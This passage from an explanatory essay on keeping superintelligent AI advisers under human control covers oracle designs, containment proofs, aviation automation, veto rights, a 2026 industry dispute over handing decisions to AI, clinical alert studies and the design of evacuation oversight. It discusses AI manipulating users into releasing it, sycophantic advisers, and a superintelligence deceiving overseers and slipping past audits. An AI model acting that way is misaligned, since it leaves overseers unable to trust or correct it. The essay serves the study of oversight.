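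The drawback is that the oracle always describes a world in which it stayed silent. This is fine for warnings. A forecast of 40,000 deaths in an epidemic is useful if it leads a government to prevent most of them. But the oracle can't recommend a plan this way, because people can't follow a plan they haven't read, so there is no outcome to score. People could ask it to predict what a team of experts would recommend after a year's work without its help. That would save them a year, but it wouldn't give them anything the experts couldn't have found.

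The subsystem also has to hide some answers at random, so that nobody reads them. If it hides 1% of them, a government facing a single emergency has a 1% chance of getting no answer. When reading an answer changes the outcome, only the hidden answers are a fair test of accuracy, and collecting 300 of them at that rate would take about 30,000 questions.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle can transmit only a little information, for example by choosing from a short list that people have written. It can't compose a persuasive essay or propose a harmful plan of its own. Suppose a city's engineers have approved five designs for a flood barrier, worth 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, but don't know which is which. Picking at random is worth 60 on average. An honest oracle would choose the design worth 80, and a dishonest one could at worst choose the design worth 40. But if the best possible design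 is worth 200 and no engineer has thought of it, the oracle can't suggest it.

The limit on information also weakens with repeated use. One choice among eight options carries three bits, but a hundred such choices carry 300 bits, enough to distinguish about 10⁹⁰ different messages.

Armstrong and O'Rourke argue that neither design would manipulate its users into releasing it, even under pessimistic assumptions. This seems right for a system that pursues only the reward its designers chose. But training may not produce such a system, and neither design prevents unintentional errors.

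### The halting problem

Some researchers think they can show mathematically that people could never guarantee control. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that strict containment of a superintelligence is infeasible even in theory. (The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in 2021.) Their argument builds on Alan Turing's proof from 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. It goes roughly like this:

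1. Suppose someone had a checker that could examine any program and its input, and always tell correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any harmless program T, and write a new program that first runs T and then does something harmful.
3. If T stops, the new program goes on to do harm. If T runs for ever, it never reaches the harmful step.
4. The checker could therefore decide whether T stops. Turing proved that nothing can do this for every T, so the checker can't exist.

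The reasoning is valid, but it applies to a checker that must judge every possible program. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence will contain every program a universal computer could run. Developers can instead build one system for which they have a proof and refuse to run anything else. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that the core of an operating system called seL4, about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. They could do this despite Turing's theorem because they wrote the code to make such a proof possible.

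A checker can also be useful without being perfect. If it rejects every program it can't prove safe, it will never let a harmful one through, although it will reject some harmless ones. People who want to switch a program off after an hour only need to check that it will do no irreversible harm in that hour, not whether it would ever stop by itself.

The practical obstacles are much more serious than the theorem. Nobody has a formal definition of harm to people that a checker could use. Today's leading models also consist of enormous numbers of parameters set by training, and no one knows how to prove much about their behaviour. A developer could in principle build a superintelligence whose behaviour was easier to prove things about, but might well be slower than competitors who didn't.

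### Babies and ants

If proofs aren't available, people might look for cases where a weaker party already controls a stronger one. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said the only example he knew was a baby controlling its mother. He proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would still care about people once it became more intelligent than them. He admitted that he didn't know how to do this technically.

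Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought this was the wrong way to frame the problem and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of LeCun's own idea, which is to build AI that can pursue only the objectives people give it, within fixed guardrails.

A baby doesn't control its mother in the sense used here. It can get her attention by crying, but it can't refuse a vaccination or replace her if she makes bad decisions. Hinton's comparison describes people who receive good care, which might be a good outcome but isn't control. Babies also grow up and make their own decisions. When a mother neglects her child, relatives, doctors or courts can step in, but people might have nobody to turn to if a superintelligence neglected them.

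In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers a much wider gap in capability. He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them and assumes that whatever arrangement the ants choose works as designed. Even so, the ants lack the concepts to choose well.

| What the ants arrange | What happens |
|---|---|
| Humans do tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | Humans never study disease, and colonies die of one |
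| Humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters | Humans breed anteaters on farms so that they can kill more of them |
| Humans may only give information | Humans can point out food and predators but can't explain a deadly fungus |
| Humans may take only actions that ants would recognise | Humans lead infected ants away but may not develop an antifungal drug |
| Humans may do anything except alter the ants' way of life | Humans fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants, who never leave Earth |
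| Humans do what ants would want if they understood everything | A human council argues over theories of what that would be |

The humans who may only give information are oracles. Even when they honestly tell the ants where a predator is, many ants can't get away in time. In the last arrangement, the humans effectively decide for the ants, because nobody can ask an ant whether it would like to travel at close to the speed of light.

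Conitzer says that the comparison of people to ants may not fit the AI that people build. Perhaps people could learn every important truth with enough time and help, and so could still contribute usefully to decisions. He doubts this, and points out that a century after physicists developed quantum theory, people still lack a good intuitive understanding of it. He finds it more plausible that AI will become vastly better than people at some things while remaining worse at others. Many current approaches to AI safety may suit that situation, even if they would fail for a mind as far above people as people are above ants.

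Unlike Conitzer's ants, people can also run a trial of a drug without understanding how it works. But they have to choose what the trial measures, and a poor choice can make a bad result look good. For example, an ant that counted only dead anteaters would have concluded that the humans on the farms were doing an excellent job.

### From advice to orders in the cockpit

People can also lose control gradually, by coming to treat advice that is usually right as an instruction. People in aviation have done this with systems that outperform pilots at only one narrow task.

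On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich, who was working alone while his colleague rested, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. A few seconds later, the planes' collision-avoidance systems, which coordinate by radio, told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the contradiction, but the crew followed the controller, who did not know what the systems were advising. The Boeing's crew followed their system, so both planes descended. They collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

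German investigators found that the rules for using the system were incomplete and partly contradictory. Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in much the same way 17 months earlier. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, made the rule clear. Pilots must follow the system even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

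The rule makes sense because the two systems choose opposite directions, which works reliably only if both crews obey. If each crew independently obeyed 90% of the time, both would obey in only 81% of encounters. So a pilot who judges each case on its merits can ruin a manoeuvre that would have worked, even if their judgement is usually good.

The US Air Force went further with automatic ground-collision avoidance, which it began installing in F-16 fighters in 2014. Warnings weren't enough because some pilots about to hit the ground were disoriented or had lost consciousness in a tight turn. The system compares the plane's predicted path with a map of the terrain. Just before a crash becomes unavoidable, it rolls the plane upright and climbs without waiting for the pilot's approval, then returns control. It has saved more than ten pilots. Pilots can override it or switch it off, but an unconscious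 pilot can't do either.

In both cases, people gave up control over a single decision but kept control over the rule. The air force can study each activation, change the software or remove it. This works because these emergencies last less than a minute and resemble one another, and a mistake affects only one or two aircraft. A government that agreed to always obey its adviser about war would get few chances to revise that rule.

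### A right to refuse that nobody uses

If people never use their right to refuse an adviser's advice, whether that right counts as control depends on what would happen if they tried to use it. An emergency brake that no one has pulled for thirty years can still stop the train. The British monarch can legally refuse assent to any bill that Parliament passes, but none has done so since 1708, and one who refused today on personal judgement would cause a constitutional crisis and probably lose.

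A record of approvals can't show whether people control their adviser. Officials who have accepted 1,000 recommendations in a row may have read each one carefully and found nothing wrong, or stopped reading after the first fifty. They have control only if they would notice at least some of the bad recommendations and their refusal would stand.

To stay in control, people must also be able to refuse the adviser's help without suffering much harm. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that their adviser's new plan for a city would do 1,000 units of damage, or 100 units on average. If they refuse the plan, they have to run the city without the adviser. In the first year that would do 5 units of damage, so they refuse. Ten years later, the engineers who could run the water system by hand have retired, and running the city without the adviser would do 500 units of damage. Officials with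 the same suspicion now accept the plan, even though nobody has deceived them and they have the same legal powers as before.

Officials' wish to avoid blame pushes in the same direction, and each success of the adviser makes the next refusal harder to justify.

A veto can still have an effect without anyone using it. If an adviser expects officials to reject any plan that floods a village, it has no reason to propose one, so a long run of approvals may show that the veto is working. But this depends on the adviser being unable to change the officials' minds about flooding the village. If it can, it has no need to change the plan to get their approval.

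### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI companies argued in public about whether people should deliberately give up some decisions. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by the news site Axios, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. On this view, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide is irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, which they think should replace most human driving once statistics show they are safer.

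Mills also cited a February interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favoured letting AI take over decisions in "life-critical" cases. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson added that the company trains its models not to undermine human oversight.

Executives at other companies objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, had warned of a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will displace people as the driving force of society. He thinks people in the industry share this view because they find the outcome inevitable, whether or not they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's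 *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes one such person, an employee of a large AI company. He did not want AI to rule people permanently, but he could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed, and he feared human extinction more.

Amodei replied on the day the article appeared. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), published in Newsweek, reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will. He distinguished between AI that governs a society, which he opposes, and AI that completes a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He compared government by AI to autocracy, which he said would not be justified even if it were more efficient. He also wanted people to keep supervising AI that helps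 to build its successors. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks.

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei.

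Both sides reject government by AI, and Castro suggests that they may differ less in practice than in rhetoric. Amodei's earlier remarks fit his reply if by "life-critical" cases he meant tasks like driving. His distinction is harder to apply inside a government. A national budget involves many separate tasks, such as forecasting revenue, ranking projects and drafting the law. If AI completes each of them from start to finish and ministers only sign the result, they have largely handed over the budget without anyone having decided to. The comparison with cars also works best where there is a long record of similar cases, as there is with millions of car journeys but rarely with wars.

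Amodei's complaint about slogans is fair, but OpenAI soon proposed something more definite. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Limiting this gap would let people follow more of the advice they received, but they would give up whatever a more capable adviser might have found. The limits would also have to bind every leading developer, and somebody would have to measure how far ahead of people a system was.

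Much of the safety of current systems already comes from their limited capabilities. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning aims that their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

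Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company had the right to veto their review, but it removed nothing. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more of the company's private data. METR again agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. A superintelligence would by definition be far past any such threshold, and people could no longer rely on its limitations to keep them safe.

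## How should advisory and oversight systems be designed?

If people can't count on an adviser's limitations to keep them safe, they have to rely on rules and habits for using it. These determine how people receive advice, how the adviser reports doubt, and who is accountable for following or refusing a recommendation. The best evidence on such rules comes from medicine, where clinics and hospitals have tried several ways of delivering similar advice.

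### Getting clinicians to act on warnings

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a year's internship see most patients. In February 2024 it gave them an AI tool that commented on a case when they clicked a button. Penda's reviewers found no unsafe advice in 100 cases, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

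Penda then rebuilt the tool to run in the background. The new version, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check each part of the clinician's notes as soon as it was complete. A green tick meant no concern, and a yellow bell offered advice that the clinician could open or ignore. A red pop-up warned of a serious problem, and the clinician had to acknowledge it before going on. Clinicians still made every decision.

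Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics, where a random half of the clinicians had an AI decision support tool. Physicians rated a sample of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Treatment errors were still common, since the results imply that they fell from about 57% of visits to 49%.

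The tool made little difference until Penda introduced it differently. The software recorded the alerts that clinicians without the tool would have seen, so Korom and colleagues could compare how many visits in each group ended with an unresolved red alert.

| | First month | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with an unresolved red alert, with the tool | 35–40% | 20% |
| Visits with an unresolved red alert, without it | 35–40% | 40% |
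| Reduction in diagnostic errors | 6% | 16% |
| Reduction in treatment errors | 4% | 13% |

The reductions in the first month could be due to chance. Penda had cut the tool's average response time to under three seconds, and experienced colleagues coached other clinicians with real cases in which an alert had helped. Penda also showed clinicians how their share of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. Timing mattered too, because in early tests the tool checked a case when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had usually explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back.

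Pressing people to clear alerts also pushes them to obey bad ones, so Penda was right to review the quality of its red alerts before it started coaching. Clinicians might also learn to write notes just to clear the alerts. The physicians' ratings suggest that this didn't explain the whole improvement, but nobody randomised the coaching, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote it.

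It is also unclear whether patients benefited. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of the same tool with about 9,700 patients and no extra incentives to use it. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the result favoured the tool, but the difference could be due to chance. A trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). The tool costs only four cents per patient, so even a small benefit could justify it. One clinician told a reporter that she thought a baby had a cold until an alert prompted her to listen to his heart, which turned out to have a defect.

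Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts, and the experts judged 92% of them safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases. Clinicians thus often failed to follow the advice fully, even though it was usually right and the warnings were impossible to overlook.

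### Warnings that doctors override

Doctors override most of the alerts that hospital software gives them about dangerous drug combinations. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that doctors override 79.8% of these alerts. An earlier review, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the figure at 90%, even after hospitals had greatly reduced the number of alerts. Many overrides are sensible, because the doctor already knows about the risk or the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. Depending on the study, reviewers judged anywhere from 3.2% to over 90% of overrides inappropriate.

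The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people who receive many unhelpful warnings stop reading them carefully. Sorting alerts by seriousness may help. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that a hospital's mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, its warnings 54% and its reminders 1%. Reminders made up more than 40% of all alerts. But mandatory alerts may succeed because doctors have no choice, in which case a wrong alert would stop a prescription just as effectively.

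An adviser may therefore get more of its good advice read if it gives less advice overall. Suppose it sends officials 100 warnings a day, of which 5 are important, and they read one in five. On average, they read one important warning. If it sends only the 10 that look most serious, 4 of them important, and officials read 80%, they read about three important warnings. However, the fifth important warning never reaches them, and whoever chooses the 10 has a lot of influence. If the adviser chooses, people outside the government should regularly read a random sample of the warnings it held back.

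Some proposed remedies could make matters worse. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes software that learns how each doctor responds to alerts and suppresses some alerts based on those responses. If a doctor wrongly ignores one kind of alert, the software may learn to hide it. Hospitals can also require a reason for each override, but O'Sullivan and colleagues found that common answers such as "Will monitor" explained very little.

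### Rewarding an adviser for admitting ignorance

Warnings would deserve more attention if they came only from advisers that rarely guess. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guesses instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

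A model can answer many questions correctly and still guess often. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the same test. The table shows how two hypothetical advisers with hallucination rates of 59% and 4% would do on 100 questions.

| Adviser | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of its answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows more, often guesses | 60 | 24 | 16 | 71% |
| Knows less, seldom guesses | 50 | 2 | 48 | 96% |

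The adviser that knows more is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a right one. A listener who can't tell when an adviser is guessing would usually prefer the one that knows less.

Developers can discourage guessing through the way they score answers. The firm's main index for this test (Artificial Analysis) rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones equally and gives nothing for declining, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer costs k points and a right one earns 1, it pays to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds

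k / (1 + k).

A penalty of 19 points for a wrong answer raises the confidence threshold for answering to 95%. People would miss more useful advice, because the model would not answer even at 90% confidence.

Asking for probabilities avoids this loss. If an adviser believes that an event has probability p but reports r, and its penalty is the square of its error, it should expect an average penalty of

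p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The second term is zero only when the adviser reports its actual probability estimate. If its estimate is 20% and it reports 50%, its expected penalty rises from 0.16 to 0.25.

To build a record from such forecasts, a government has to publish each one in advance, with a date and a rule for deciding whether it came true, and then score all of them. The score should reward informative forecasts as well as accurate percentages. Suppose a river floods on 10% of days in the wet season. A forecaster who always says 10% is right about the frequency but doesn't help anyone choose when to act. Their average squared error is 0.09. A forecaster who correctly identifies the fifth of days on which the chance is 50%, and says 0% on the rest, has an average squared error of 0.05.

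It also helps to score something that the listener's response won't change, such as the river's height instead of the number of deaths.

### Duties to respond and rights to refuse

People can ignore an adviser even if the adviser has a good record. At Armero, no official had to give the geologists a public answer. British law requires ministers to answer their official climate advisers publicly. The Climate Change Act of 2008 created the Climate Change Committee, an independent body that recommends a limit on the country's emissions for each five-year period and reports to Parliament every year on progress. Ministers can set a different limit but must publish their reasons, and they must answer each progress report by a fixed date.

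The committee can't order the government to do anything, yet governments set the first six limits broadly in line with its advice. But the High Court found the government's plans for meeting the limits unlawful in 2022 and again in 2024. A duty to respond to advice seems better at getting governments to make decisions than at getting them to carry those decisions out.

Requiring ministers to explain only their refusals of an AI adviser's recommendations would also make misplaced trust more likely. Approval would become the easy choice, particularly when ministers can't follow the adviser's reasoning well enough to argue with it. The law could require them to explain approvals too, by stating what they checked and who disagreed. Doctors have given vague reasons for overriding alerts, which suggests that someone would have to read the ministers' statements and send back the vague ones.

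The European Union's AI Act focuses on people's power to reject an AI system's output. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. When police or others use AI to identify someone remotely by their face or other biometric data, at least two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

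An amendment postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military or national security purposes, so an AI used only to advise a cabinet on war would be exempt.

Article 14 ensures that overseers can reject a system's output, but not that they can tell when they should. Warning them about over-reliance may do little, since the students who argued with a misleading AI had also read that it might be wrong. The requirement that two people check each match separately is more promising. If each person misses 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will miss the same false match 4% of the time. But if the second person signs because the first one did, the pair still misses 20%.

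### Advisers that leaders have audited

Even if no law required it, leaders might listen to AI advisers that their allies had audited because the advice would serve their aims and shield them from blame, as Carl Shulman argued in his interview with 80,000 Hours.

In his COVID-19 example, local officials in Wuhan may have played down early reports to protect their careers. An AI adviser could have told them what made sense for the country, and if anyone complained, they could have pointed to its advice. National leaders could have used their own systems to read the mixed reports from lower officials and estimate the damage to the ruling party. Later, an adviser could have told President Trump that challenge trials, which deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, would bring a vaccine months sooner and improve his chances of re-election. European governments that haggled over vaccine prices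 could have learned that they were losing $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved.

A small calculation shows how protection from blame could change an official's decision. Suppose an official can pay early for a vaccine that has a 60% chance of succeeding. Success would earn the official 2 units of credit, and failure would bring 10 units of blame. Paying early is worth −2.8 to the official on average, so they do nothing, even if the public would gain enormously. Now suppose a trusted AI publicly recommends paying. Blame for a failure falls to 3 units, and an official who ignores the advice gets 5 units of blame if the vaccine would have worked. Paying is now worth 0 on average and doing nothing is worth −3, so the official pays.

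The official would make the same choice if the AI had invented the 60% figure. Protection from blame makes people follow an adviser whether or not it is right, so the value of that protection depends on how well the adviser has been audited. Even skilled auditors can't yet give strong assurances. METR, for example, doubts whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk from Anthropic's models.

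Rob Wiblin objected that Trump's opponents might have asked their own advisers how to delay the vaccine until after the election. Shulman answered that much of the public would find this horrible, and that such sabotage works only when voters blame the wrong side. AI could help voters assign blame correctly, for instance by separating the harm caused by a hurricane from the harm caused by a poor response.

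As for public distrust, Shulman thought few people would choose a service that openly lied to them, and noted that even the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* was named "truth". But he conceded that people might want an AI that protected their religious or political beliefs if it gave them a respectable excuse. His best guess was that AI would greatly improve public understanding overall, although governments such as North Korea's could use it to strengthen their propaganda and end up deluding themselves.

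Some outcomes may also be unknowable without experiments that nobody can run. Shulman replied that some people already forecast political and social events better than others, so there must be some skill to improve on, and AI would put vastly more effort into forecasting. This is a good reason to expect better forecasts, but it doesn't show how much better they can get. A superintelligence might predict wars more accurately than any person and still often be wrong.

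Even honest advice can hurt the public if it serves a leader's aims. In Shulman's example, a faster vaccine was good for both the president and the public, but if their interests conflicted, an adviser that worked for the president would help the president. For AI in the police and military, Shulman wants rival parties to audit the systems together and approve their principles by a large majority. Public advisers could go through the same process, though it would be slow, and each party might prefer an adviser of its own.

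### Advisers with shared methods

Goldhaber describes two ways advisers with shared methods could help the world avoid an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, if it really is dangerous. In one, each person's adviser explains the risk, and people realise that everyone else is hearing much the same. A large majority then demands a halt. In the other, rival governments use advisers to understand how each would respond to racing or sabotage, and find an agreement that suits them all. He insists that nobody should build the advisers to promote a particular policy, because people would then have no reason to trust them.

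He also lists six ways the proposal could fail:

- **Sycophancy.** Advisers might reinforce what each user already believes.
- **Validation.** People may be unable to confirm that the advice is wise.
- **Bias.** Developers have a motive to play down the risks of AI.
- **Truth-washing.** Many groups will say that their AI is truthful, and people may not be able to tell which ones are.
- **Disempowerment.** Relying on advisers could be the first step towards replacing human decision-makers.
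- **Speed.** Trustworthy advisers may take longer to build than merely clever ones.

Public scoring would help with bias and truth-washing on questions whose answers eventually become known. It would not help with the problem of speed, and careful checking would make that problem worse.

Advisory systems built with the same methods could make the same mistakes, and if they are effectively copies of one system, their agreement would add almost no evidence that their advice is right. Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing on standards of evidence and scoring rules while having separate developers build the systems.

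### Ordering an evacuation on an AI's forecast

Suppose a river town of 10,000 people has an AI adviser that forecasts floods, and its council has agreed in advance when to evacuate. An evacuation costs $6 million and leads to one death on average, from accidents or the strain of moving sick people. If the levee broke, an evacuation would save about 50 lives. The council normally spends up to $4 million to prevent a death. Valuing each life at that amount, an evacuation costs $10 million in total and would be worth $200 million if the levee broke. The town should therefore evacuate when the chance of a break exceeds 5% (10/200).

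One evening, the AI estimates a 20% chance that the river will pass the danger mark within a day, and a 40% chance that the levee will break if it does, so the chance of both is 8%. Several people then have an hour to check the parts they understand.

| Who checks | What they check | What they find |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrologist | River gauges, and the AI's record on similar forecasts | Of 300 forecasts of about 20%, 57 came true (19%) |
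| Levee engineer | The weak points that the AI named | The chance of a break is nearer 30% than 40% |
| A rival AI from another developer | Errors in the forecast and the plan | One of the shelters is on low ground |
| Emergency manager | Whether the town can carry out the plan | There are enough buses, and moving everyone takes eight hours |
| Mayor | Whether the checked figure exceeds the threshold | 20% × 30% = 6%, so the town should evacuate |

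The hydrologist writes down an estimate before seeing the AI's. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used this order with health workers in Nigeria, who drafted a care plan before they saw an AI's feedback. On-site physicians could then compare the plans without knowing which ones had AI help. If the town keeps both estimates, it can see over time whether the hydrologist and the AI are each adding anything.

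If the checked figure is above 5% at the end of the hour, the evacuation starts unless the mayor refuses. Evacuation is the default because at Armero nobody gave the order. The mayor can refuse by naming the estimate they reject and explaining why, and the refusal expires after three hours unless they renew it. Each refusal goes straight to the regional governor. The hydrologist and the engineer can also phone the governor directly, so no manager can keep their dissent from the top, as happened before the Challenger launch. If the figure is between 1% and 5%, the town moves hospital patients and calls in the buses, so that there is less to do if the risk rises.

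Suppose the AI's estimate is 60% and the hydrologist's is 1%. With a threshold this low, the mayor doesn't need to trust the AI much. Giving its estimate a weight of just 10% makes the combined estimate 6.9%, which is enough to evacuate. But a faulty or dishonest AI could then trigger an evacuation at any time. The council could therefore reduce the AI's weight each time its river forecasts were inaccurate and slowly restore it when they were accurate. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a related rule for AI agents that becomes more cautious after losses and less cautious after safe outcomes.

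This would be a bad rule for an action that nobody can undo. If the AI recommended blowing up a levee upstream to flood a valley and spare the town, nobody should act until the mayor, the engineer and the governor had all agreed and somebody had confirmed that the valley was empty.

At a 6% chance, about 16 of every 17 evacuations will prove unnecessary. Residents should know this beforehand, and the council could reimburse their lost wages. People's tolerance of false tornado warnings is only mildly reassuring, because a night in a shelter across town is much more trouble than a few minutes in a basement.

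A few times a year, the governor's office sends the town a forecast with a deliberate error, and cancels the exercise before anyone leaves home. Airports test their staff similarly, by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of luggage. If the town's staff catch 15 of 20 such errors, they would miss about a quarter of bad forecasts of that kind. The exercises also keep the hydrologist and the engineer in practice, though they have to be paid for work that the AI usually does better. But people invent these errors, so a superintelligence that wanted to mislead the town would probably get past the staff more often.
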